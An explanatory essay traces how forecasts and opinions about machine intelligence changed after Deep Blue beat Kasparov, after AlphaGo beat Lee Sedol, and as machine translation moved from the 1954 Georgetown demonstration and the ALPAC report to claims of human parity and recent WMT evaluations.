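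The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's forecast well before it was due. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 35 moves, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that programs played badly because they could only "count out" particular moves, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially, whereas a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board through a vague awareness of the whole position. Dreyfus therefore placed chess among the activities in which significant progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only known model.

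Two years later, Richard Greenblatt's chess program soundly beat Dreyfus in a game at MIT that Papert arranged and later described in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). When a newsletter printed the game above Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, he protested that the remark was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. Papert replied that this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was not a significant development, then the limit Dreyfus had announced was beyond most human players, and the researchers he had called deluded could still achieve most of what they wanted. If it was significant, his way of finding the limit didn't work. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

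Douglas Hofstadter tied chess to general intelligence even more closely in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence rather than being only a chess program, and might announce that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage and says that events have thoroughly disproved it.

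### The 1997 match

IBM's Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov won the match with three wins and two draws. In a Time article, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that a pawn sacrifice in the first game had given him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and resigned the second in a position that looked hopeless. Overnight, his team found with a computer that he could have drawn it. His adviser Frederic Friedel told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov never understood how the machine had played that game, and that it probably cost him the match. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, Kasparov blundered early and resigned after about an hour, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

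Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* traces the suspicion to an illogical move in the first game that looked to him like human desperation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, later explained that the program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard had made it play a move at random.

Somebody could have tested the auxiliary hypothesis that humans had helped Deep Blue against the machine's records, but IBM refused to release them during the match. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought the refusal reasonable because the records would have shown Kasparov how Deep Blue chose its moves. Kasparov wanted a rematch with a neutral sponsor and guaranteed that he would tear the machine to pieces. He was still shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine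 Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* In 2003 he drew with a different program in what he called the first fair match between a man and a machine. He has since accepted that the contest between humans and machines ended for good soon after 1997.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

A program like Deep Blue searches its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. A position has about 38 legal moves on average, so no computer can follow every line to the end of the game. The program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Deep Blue's rule used about 8,000 factors, according to a 1999 essay by the philosopher John Searle in The New York Review of Books.

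The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose it can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent can choose between a reply that leaves the program 3 points ahead and one that leaves it 9 behind. After B, the opponent's replies leave the program either level or 1 point ahead. The opponent will pick the worse result for the program each time, so A is worth −9 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. This procedure is called minimax. As a shortcut, once the program has calculated that B is worth 0 and found the reply to A that leaves it 9 behind, it can ignore the other replies to A.

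Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. It usually looked 12 to 18 single moves ahead, depending on the account, and followed some lines much further. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that it examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. They thought a human player almost never considers more than 1,000.

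But they denied that speed explained the victory. With shortcuts like the one above, each extra single move of depth multiplied Deep Blue's work by only four or five. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since 1996, which by this reckoning added about half a move of depth. Grandmasters, however, saw a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better scoring, and an ability to value pieces differently in different positions. A bishop, for example, might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

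They were inferring this from outside IBM, which had published little, and Simon had been arguing for 40 years that knowledge mattered more than speed. Kasparov's poor play must also account for some of the result. Even if they were right about the improvement since 1996, a machine limited to 1,000 positions a move would not have been good enough to play Kasparov. "Brute force" fairly describes what made Deep Blue competitive, but it doesn't fully explain how it won.

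### Does brute force count?

Many people took the phrase to mean that Deep Blue had no intelligence, because it searched "blindly". McDermott, an AI researcher, had told his students in 1996 that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He admitted his mistake, then argued against this view of Deep Blue. He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into parts that, like single neurons, are not intelligent. If a grandmaster's insight comes from unconsciously comparing a position with 10,000 others, a computer doing the same thing would look just as blind.

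McDermott and Hofstadter both compared Deep Blue to an aircraft but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said in 1996 that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap. They agreed about what the machine did, so their dispute was largely over the word "think".

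The argument from brute force is much stronger as a claim about what else such a machine could do. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see everything, and adding up the pieces gives a usable score. Few problems outside board games are like that. McDermott pointed out that Deep Blue could not recognize a chess piece, and Davis pointed out that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory, and that the success of minimax drew researchers away from more general methods. People who came to see chess as a weaker proxy for intelligence were therefore largely right.

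They would deserve more credit if they had predicted that brute force would succeed. Shannon had described the method in 1950 but expected it to be slow and weak, and Dreyfus had treated it as a dead end. Of the early disputants, Papert came closest to predicting its success when he asked about much larger computers. By the late 1980s the method was plainly working, and McCarthy (1989) noted in a draft that a machine had beaten a grandmaster by doing millions of times as much computation. Critics in the 1990s could honestly say that brute force was no surprise, though it had surprised most of the people who chose chess as a test of thought.

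Searle acknowledged that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI enthusiast, had predicted the date of Deep Blue's victory to within a year, though he thought little of Kurzweil's other forecasts. Kurzweil had also predicted that people would respond by saying that chess was not important.

### What followed from the 1979 view

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in February 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." In his book he had treated chess as a creative pursuit like music and literature, but he now ranked it below them because it lacked their emotional depth.

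That was the right conclusion about chess. He had said that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone, and a program with no general intelligence was now approaching that level. But the failed forecast was also evidence against the judgment that had produced it. Suppose someone believes that championship chess and great music both require general intelligence. They are 90% sure that their sense for such things is good, meaning right 95% of the time, and they think it is otherwise no better than a coin toss. They should start out about 90% confident about music. After being wrong about chess, they should be only 47% sure that their sense is good and about 71% confident about music.

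Deep Blue gave such a person little reason to think general machine intelligence was near, but good reason to expect machines to do more things that seemed to need it. Hofstadter did look into this in the autumn of 1997, when he organized symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. Stanford News Service announced them in *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*. They covered chess and Go, literature, humor, and a program by the composer David Cope that imitated musical styles. Hofstadter did not announce a larger change of mind about AI until 2023.

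Davis drew a less defensible lesson from the 1996 match. He argued that it proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He added that the point would stand even if a later program beat everyone. But Kasparov's win could be evidence for the power of abstract thought only if a loss would be evidence against it, at least within chess.

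### Had the critics moved the goalposts?

The day after the match, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Dreyfus on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer of having been sure, thirty years earlier, that no machine could play chess. Dreyfus denied this and said he had held from the beginning that a computer could, in principle, play world-championship chess. The 1965 paper doesn't quite support either of them. Its line about amateur chess does describe the programs of the time, but Dreyfus also placed chess beyond a boundary that he thought digital computers could not cross. In 1997 he placed it within that boundary, as an isolated formal game that "everybody knew" computers would win.

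Dreyfus does moderately well on the three questions for sorting such cases. His remaining criterion, coping with the everyday world, was in his work from the start, and people satisfy it. He also granted that performance is what counts, but he named no particular task. Dennett asked him to name a few things a robot could never do, and to promise not to complain later that it had done them in the wrong style.

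John McCarthy has the most consistent record. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He took the enormous amount of computing that Deep Blue needed as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence, and he had said much the same in 1989. His standard was playing well with very little calculation, which humans already did, and he proposed testing machines in tournaments with severe limits on computing. Machines have since made progress toward that standard. Kasparov notes that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

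Searle had not changed his standard either, but only because no performance could have met it. In his essay, he adapted an argument he had published in 1980, imagining a man who wins chess games by looking up symbols in a rule book without knowing that they stand for chess positions. If the man doesn't understand chess, Searle argued, neither does a computer running the same program. If his argument is right, a victory is equally likely whether or not machines can understand anything, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the victory gave Searle no reason to update. For the same reason, his view gave no basis for predicting what machines would do next, and he was willing to assume that they would do everything Kurzweil said.

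The reasons for these reactions are harder to establish. Hofstadter may have learned from a counterexample. He may also have wanted to keep deep thought for humans, since he said that a computer creating music or literature at an artistic level would be "a terrible thing". Motivated reasoning could explain why the brute-force argument was popular, but people could equally have accepted it because it was mostly sound. Hindsight bias might explain why Dreyfus thought everybody had known. Davis recalled finding the 1979 forecast far-fetched when he first read it, but added that hindsight might be misleading him.

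To separate these explanations, we would need to know how likely each person had thought a machine victory was and what they had expected to conclude from one, but hardly anyone recorded either. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan did report his surprise, writing that he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily". A few lines later he described the human defeat as inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

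## Go: from the 1997 forecasts to AlphaGo

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) proposed Go as a harder test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and thought it could take longer.

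The reporter also wrote that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI "is truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 a program called AlphaGo met that criterion, and the reporter withdrew it.

### Why Go looked so hard

Go was hard for computers partly because it has so many possible positions. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on average, several times as many as a chess player, so four moves can lead to 1.6 billion positions in Go, against 1.5 million in chess. The New York Times estimated that a Go program as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even if it skipped most lines of play.

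Judging a position was an even bigger problem, according to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014). Adding up the pieces, as chess programs do, doesn't help in Go, because the stones are all alike and one new stone can doom a large group that looked strong. Experts can often sense whether a group is "alive", meaning safe from capture, but programmers couldn't turn that sense into rules. The reporter concluded that a decent Go program would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence".

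ChessBase's *Forget chess*, a reply to a 2002 article that made a similar argument, predicted that programmers would more likely find a brute-force solution first, as they had for chess. That looked right for a while. From about 2005, Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which in its simplest form needs no judgment of positions. The program tries a move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If it wins 73% of these games after move A and 54% after move B, it rates A higher. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone could beat a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Schaeffer and colleagues expected this "intelligence-free artificial intelligence" to match the best humans eventually, but gave no date.

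In *The Mystery of Go*, Levinovitz (2014) asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a program would beat the best human players. Coulom suggested "maybe ten years." Levinovitz thought that might be too optimistic, and some Go players doubted it would ever happen. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had predicted in 2007 that it would take about ten years. He was nearly right about the date, but he didn't expect Monte Carlo methods to play the significant role they did.

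A commenter on a blog post that reprinted part of Levinovitz's article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. Another replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". Even the first commenter didn't expect the approach to beat existing programs, which it did less than two years later.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In January 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo worked. The program relied on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal settings.

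A policy network gave each legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because it had memorized the results when trained on many positions from the same game.

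AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. As it explored possible continuations, it favored moves that had done well so far, plus a bonus for moves that looked promising but that it had rarely tried:

*bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)*

Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is how many times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good apart from the bonus, and the policy network gives the first 40% and the second 10%. After AlphaGo has tried the first move three times and the second not at all, their bonuses are equal (0.4 ÷ 4 and 0.1 ÷ 1). If it tries the first move once more, the second will have the larger bonus, and AlphaGo will try that one next. At each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. After the search, it played the move it had tried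 most often.

The objection that the machine won by brute force was partly fair to Deep Blue, but it fits AlphaGo less well. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Without any search, its improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move. Schaeffer and colleagues had advised programmers to avoid judging positions, but AlphaGo learned to judge them. Still, the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and AlphaGo learned from 30 million examples, more than any human needs to learn Go.

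AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion, in March 2016. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo would have been unlikely to choose such a move if it had only been copying people, so its search must have outweighed what it had learned from human games. But the figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favor. Move 37 is good evidence against the claim that AlphaGo merely repeated its training games, but much weaker evidence that machines are creative in general.

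### Forecasts and the match

In February 2016, Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He judged from the October games that AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was, and thought it hadn't had time to improve enough. On the eve of the match, he became less sure after DeepMind explained the program to him, though he hadn't seen another game. He told reporters that AlphaGo might have acquired human intuition to some extent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*).

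Other people who knew the game well also favored Lee. Schaeffer and David Fotland, who had both worked on Go programs, called AlphaGo a huge and unexpected advance but still picked Lee to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In a 2016 Go forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee and 23 chose AlphaGo.

General forecasters did better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew forecasts from 571 people, whose combined estimate on the day before the match gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance. (The site now displays 98%, a figure from after play began.) One forecaster gave AlphaGo only 5%, because Lee was much stronger than Fan Hui. Like Lee, this forecaster doubted that AlphaGo could catch up in five months.

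AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. After the second game, Lee said he had never thought he was leading, CBS News reported. Forecasters then gave him only a 25% chance of winning at least one of the remaining three games, according to Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* If the games were independent and equally hard, that implied a chance of about 9% in each. His win in the fourth suggests they may have overreacted, but one game is too little evidence to be sure.

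After the third game, which decided the match, Lee said the defeat was his own and "not the defeat of human beings" (GBH, 2016). He also said that AlphaGo had weak points, and he won the fourth game the next day. After the match, he maintained that humans could still challenge the program (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). That was a reasonable reading of a 4–1 score until May 2017, when an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Lee retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the world's best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

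### What people changed their minds about

Forecast records show that people changed their minds about Go quickly. In December 2015, Metaculus asked whether a program would beat a professional during 2016. Its forecast rose from 30% to 90% on the news about Fan Hui, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). That is a 21-fold rise in the odds. On the Go forum, 46 of 53 voters in pookpooi's poll *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie and a team of Chinese professionals in 2017. The two polls may have had different voters, but that probably doesn't explain so large a reversal.

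Professional players also changed their minds about how to play. Before Fan Hui's defeat, the Go community expected computers to need a few generations to catch up, according to Youkyung Lee. During the match, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that people were rethinking moves they had regarded as bad (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Go professionals mostly kept their high opinion of Go and started learning from the machine, whereas many people had responded to Deep Blue by thinking less of chess.

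In South Korea, hundreds of thousands of people followed the match, including many who didn't play Go. Changhoon Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about it for *Us vs. Them* (2017), and found that they spoke of AlphaGo as if it were comparable to a human and feared it as a threat. Two days after the last game, the government announced that it would invest about a trillion won ($860 million) in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. A government can think AI is important without thinking that machines are close to human intelligence, so the investment shows that officials considered AI urgent, but not what they believed about its limits.

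It is harder to say whether people revised their view of AI as a whole. No survey seems to have asked the same people about AI's general abilities before and after the match, and the large 2016 survey of AI researchers came afterwards. Individual reactions varied. In *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016), a blogger who had been an AI skeptic now worried "that AI might be for real". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the result came a decade earlier than many had predicted, but on the eve of the match he had said that real human intelligence was "many decades away" (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*).

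The New York Times reporter returned to the subject in an April 2016 article, which Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." The reporter quoted his own 1997 criterion and wrote that it no longer seemed so true, because AI was still far from rivaling the human mind.

The reporter was open about changing his criterion, and he had some reason to change it. In 1997 he had assumed that Go required intuition and that a machine with intuition would be approaching human intelligence. The first assumption held up fairly well, since AlphaGo had to learn a kind of judgment that nobody could write down. The second failed because a program could learn that judgment for Go and nothing else. But people rely on judgment they can't explain in many other tasks, and AlphaGo had shown that machines could learn at least one kind from examples. That was a good reason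 to expect more of AI, better than the one Deep Blue had given. The reporter called the achievements impressive but didn't say that he now expected more.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo couldn't generalize even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need only a few. This was a fair standard because humans meet it, a machine could meet it, and part of it predated AlphaGo. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues had called single-game programs "idiot savants" and said that a program able to learn any game from its rules would be a big step toward the real goal of AI.

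DeepMind took much of that step in December 2017 with AlphaZero, a program that used one method to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules. Anyone who had dismissed AlphaGo as a trick that worked only for Go should have updated again. But most of Mitchell's objection still applied, because AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game and played millions of practice games.

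### Losing to strange play

Researchers later found a surprising weakness in strong Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though amateurs can beat the new program. It won mainly by surrounding a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned this method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Researchers have since trained KataGo to resist such attacks, but new attacks still beat it most of the time.

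This supports Mitchell's view of AlphaGo if AlphaGo shared the weakness, which nobody outside DeepMind could test. The 1997 article had described sensing whether a group is alive or dead as crucial, and KataGo failed at that. Any human who could beat Lee Sedol would notice that a huge group was about to die. So an enthusiast who concluded in 2016 that programs had acquired human intuition about Go should now be less confident.

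The trick that beats KataGo doesn't show that the 2016 result meant little. Strange moves alone weren't enough to beat AlphaGo. A voter in the forum poll had suggested that Lee play a very weird opening, and Lee tried to unsettle the program with difficult moves in the first game, which he lost. The researchers needed a program that could practice repeatedly against an unchanging copy of KataGo to find a trick that worked reliably. Nobody has tested a human champion this way, so champions may have blind spots too. But a champion would probably notice the trick after a loss or two, while KataGo can keep losing to it until someone retrains it.

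## Machine translation: from the 1966 ALPAC report to claims of human parity

Matches settled whether computers could beat the best human players at chess and Go. Translation has no equivalent test, because two good translators will render a paragraph differently and readers can reasonably disagree about which version is better. In 1954 a computer translated Russian with a vocabulary of 250 words. Machines now beat professional translators in some annual evaluations, but it is hard to identify a point at which the evidence required anyone to change their mind.

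### The first wave of optimism

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The historian John Hutchins notes that few practical examples of machine translation existed until then. The program had six grammar rules, and its builders had picked sentences those rules could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

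The demonstration was weak evidence for that forecast. A program that could translate only the chosen sentences would have passed as easily as an early version of a general translator, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. American agencies funded the research anyway, and Bar-Hillel (1959) called the field "a multi-million dollar affair".

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician who had studied machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, never expected machines to translate literature well. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954), he wrote that a novel's translator needs imagination, some creative ability, and knowledge of the author's life and society. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he was aiming at technical prose instead. By 1960 he had concluded that computers would need human help even with technical prose.

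### Bar-Hillel's box

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually needs a different word for each. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

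Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had supposed that enough surrounding words would fix the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that surrounding words do this only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge of the world. Colleagues usually suggested giving the machine that knowledge, but he called a translation machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People can't have stored all these facts, so they must infer them when needed, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his example sentence.

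He also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that a program is nearly finished once it resolves 80% of ambiguities. He expected the remaining 20% to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few percent to be impossible to resolve.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, and for about half a century he was also right that machines lacked enough of it. But "imaginable" was too strong a word, because his evidence ruled out only the kind of program people were then writing. Researchers in the early 1950s had already mentioned machines that learn, the approach that eventually worked, though nobody could yet build a very capable one.

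His standard was also stricter than the one people apply to humans. He held that a machine could not match a qualified translator without a human editor if such sentences came up even occasionally. But qualified translators make mistakes too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined professional translations used as references in evaluations from 2022 to 2024. Raters had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the passages, depending on the language pair.

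Some enthusiasts responded to the criticism by lowering the target. Masterman (1959), who ran a language research group in Cambridge, argued that fully automatic "reasonably idiomatic" translation was feasible. That was a sensible goal, but anyone who had promised high-quality translation should still have admitted that the promise had failed. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel, blamed the promise on "over-zealous propagandists" and the wishful thinking of potential users.

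The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which were paying for much of the machine translation research, wanted an independent review, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) delivered it in 1966. The committee found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. It also noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable than machine translations of ordinary scientific text a decade later. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and American funding mostly stopped for more than a decade.

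ALPAC was right about the systems it examined but too pessimistic about future ones. From 1977 the Canadian government used a program called METEO to translate weather forecasts from English into French. The forecasts had a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, so METEO avoided most of the problems Bar-Hillel had described.

### Neural translation and the claim of human parity

From 2006, Google Translate worked by splitting a sentence into short phrases, checking how people had translated those phrases in existing documents, and joining the most likely versions together. In late 2016, Google began replacing this method with a neural network that takes in the whole sentence and then produces the translation piece by piece.

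*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system cut errors by 60% on average compared with the old one. This meant that it closed about 60% of the gap between the old system's ratings and those of human translators. For Chinese into English, on a scale from 0 to 6, the old system scored 3.7, the new one 4.3 and humans 4.6.

Some users noticed the switch before they heard about it. In *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Gideon Lewis-Kraus describes how Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist in Tokyo, found one night in November that Google Translate had suddenly become much better. He stayed up testing it on literature, including a passage of Hemingway.

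In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that they had closed the remaining gap with human translators on one task. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and scored its translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and professional translations the company had commissioned averaged 68.5.

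The test favored the machine in several ways. A rater who sees single sentences can't tell whether a name changes halfway through an article. Crowd workers tend to prefer literal machine translations to freer human ones, as *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms. About half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, which are often easier to turn back into English.

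In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the effect of context by asking professional translators whether a human translation or the output of Microsoft's system better conveyed the meaning. For isolated sentences, the professionals chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41%, a difference that chance could explain. For whole articles, they chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine translation 37%. In one article, the machine had given the same WeChat feature three different names. Asked which version read better, the professionals preferred the human translation with or without context.

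In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the other two problems. Human translators did better than the machine when the comparison included only text originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human translations from machine ones.

The critics had replaced a criterion with a harder one after a machine met it, but they were justified. They do well on at least two of the three questions for sorting such cases, since the human translators met the new standard and a machine could meet it by doing as well on whole articles. They also had experimental evidence that the old test missed something. Läubli and colleagues found that professionals preferred human translations when judging whole articles but not when judging single sentences.

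In the retests, professional translators found no clear advantage for humans in conveying the meaning of single sentences, which would have been a remarkable result a few years earlier. Even skeptics who rejected the claim of parity therefore had reason to substantially revise opinions they had formed before 2016.

### Hofstadter's test sentences

Six weeks before Microsoft's announcement, Douglas Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in The Atlantic. He argued that the program processed text without understanding it, and supported this with passages it had mistranslated.

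One passage describes a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast. A human translator would see that the contrast matters and rephrase to keep it.

A German passage describes nationalist professors in Vienna after the First World War who wanted to keep *die Ungeraden* out of the universities. Google Translate translated this as "the odd", as in odd numbers, where Hofstadter wrote "undesirables". The next sentence says that women scholars were out of the question, and that the professors agreed on little else as strongly. Google Translate left out that the scholars were women and wrote that scientists "did not question anyway", then "There were few of them."

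Hofstadter saw no reason in principle why machines could not translate jokes, novels and poems. But he thought they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like ours, and that this was "still extremely far away". He had already had to give up a similar claim about chess.

Current language models handle most of these examples. When asked for French, they can translate the "pen" holding John's box as *le parc*, a playpen, and distinguish the cars as *sa voiture à lui et sa voiture à elle*. They can also recognize that the excluded scholars were women. However, people have discussed Bar-Hillel's sentence for decades and Hofstadter's for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training, which makes these successes weaker evidence.

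*More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who tried ChatGPT on examples from her own work. Google Translate had once turned an insurer's "HIP's asthma program" into Spanish for "asthma of the hip", but ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly even without the rest of the brochure. Livingstone was less impressed by its literal *patitos de hule* for "rubber duckies" in an advertisement that asked viewers to imagine water pollution as the toys. Years earlier, a colleague from Mexico City had found rubber duckies too American for the comparison to work, and Livingstone recalls that they wrote "toys" instead. But the advertisement also showed thousands of yellow ducks, so some viewers might prefer ChatGPT's version.

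Hofstadter thought that translating such passages required emotions and experiences like ours, and that machines were far from having them. If machines can now translate these passages, he was wrong about at least one of those claims, so someone who shared his view in 2018 would need to revise part of it.

### Recent evaluations

Better evidence comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organizers collect new texts for each round. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared systems in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint-best machine system in 14 pairs. Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included them.

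| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Different people rated each language, so scores can be compared only within a row. Parity can mean little, as in Maasai, where raters gave both the human and the machine less than 10 out of 100. In Egyptian Arabic, where systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, Gemini scored 60.6 and the human translator scored 78.5.

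The human translators were professionals, but their work did not get the careful editing that published translations get. Tom Kocmi told Slator, a news outlet for the language industry, that they also faced fatigue and time pressure, and called claims of human parity unreliable. Literary texts got the highest scores, which would have surprised Bar-Hillel. The organizers warn that they did not pick especially hard literary texts, and that when scores are based on counting errors, a translation with no mistakes can score well even if it loses the author's voice.

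In 2018, human translations had come out ahead again when more careful judges assessed them. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tried something similar with English–Russian translations from the 2024 round. Their 13 professional translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated passage, compared with about half a minute in the official evaluation, and found seven times as many errors. In their scores for accuracy and fluency, the human translation and the best machine both averaged 83.9. Ranked by the number and severity of errors, the human translation came third, behind two machines. Popov and colleagues think machines may have overtaken people in accuracy while still writing less fluently.

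The 2026 results look better for humans. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the rankings from the published ratings and puts human translation from scratch first. But different systems had been rated on different passages, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in passage difficulty.

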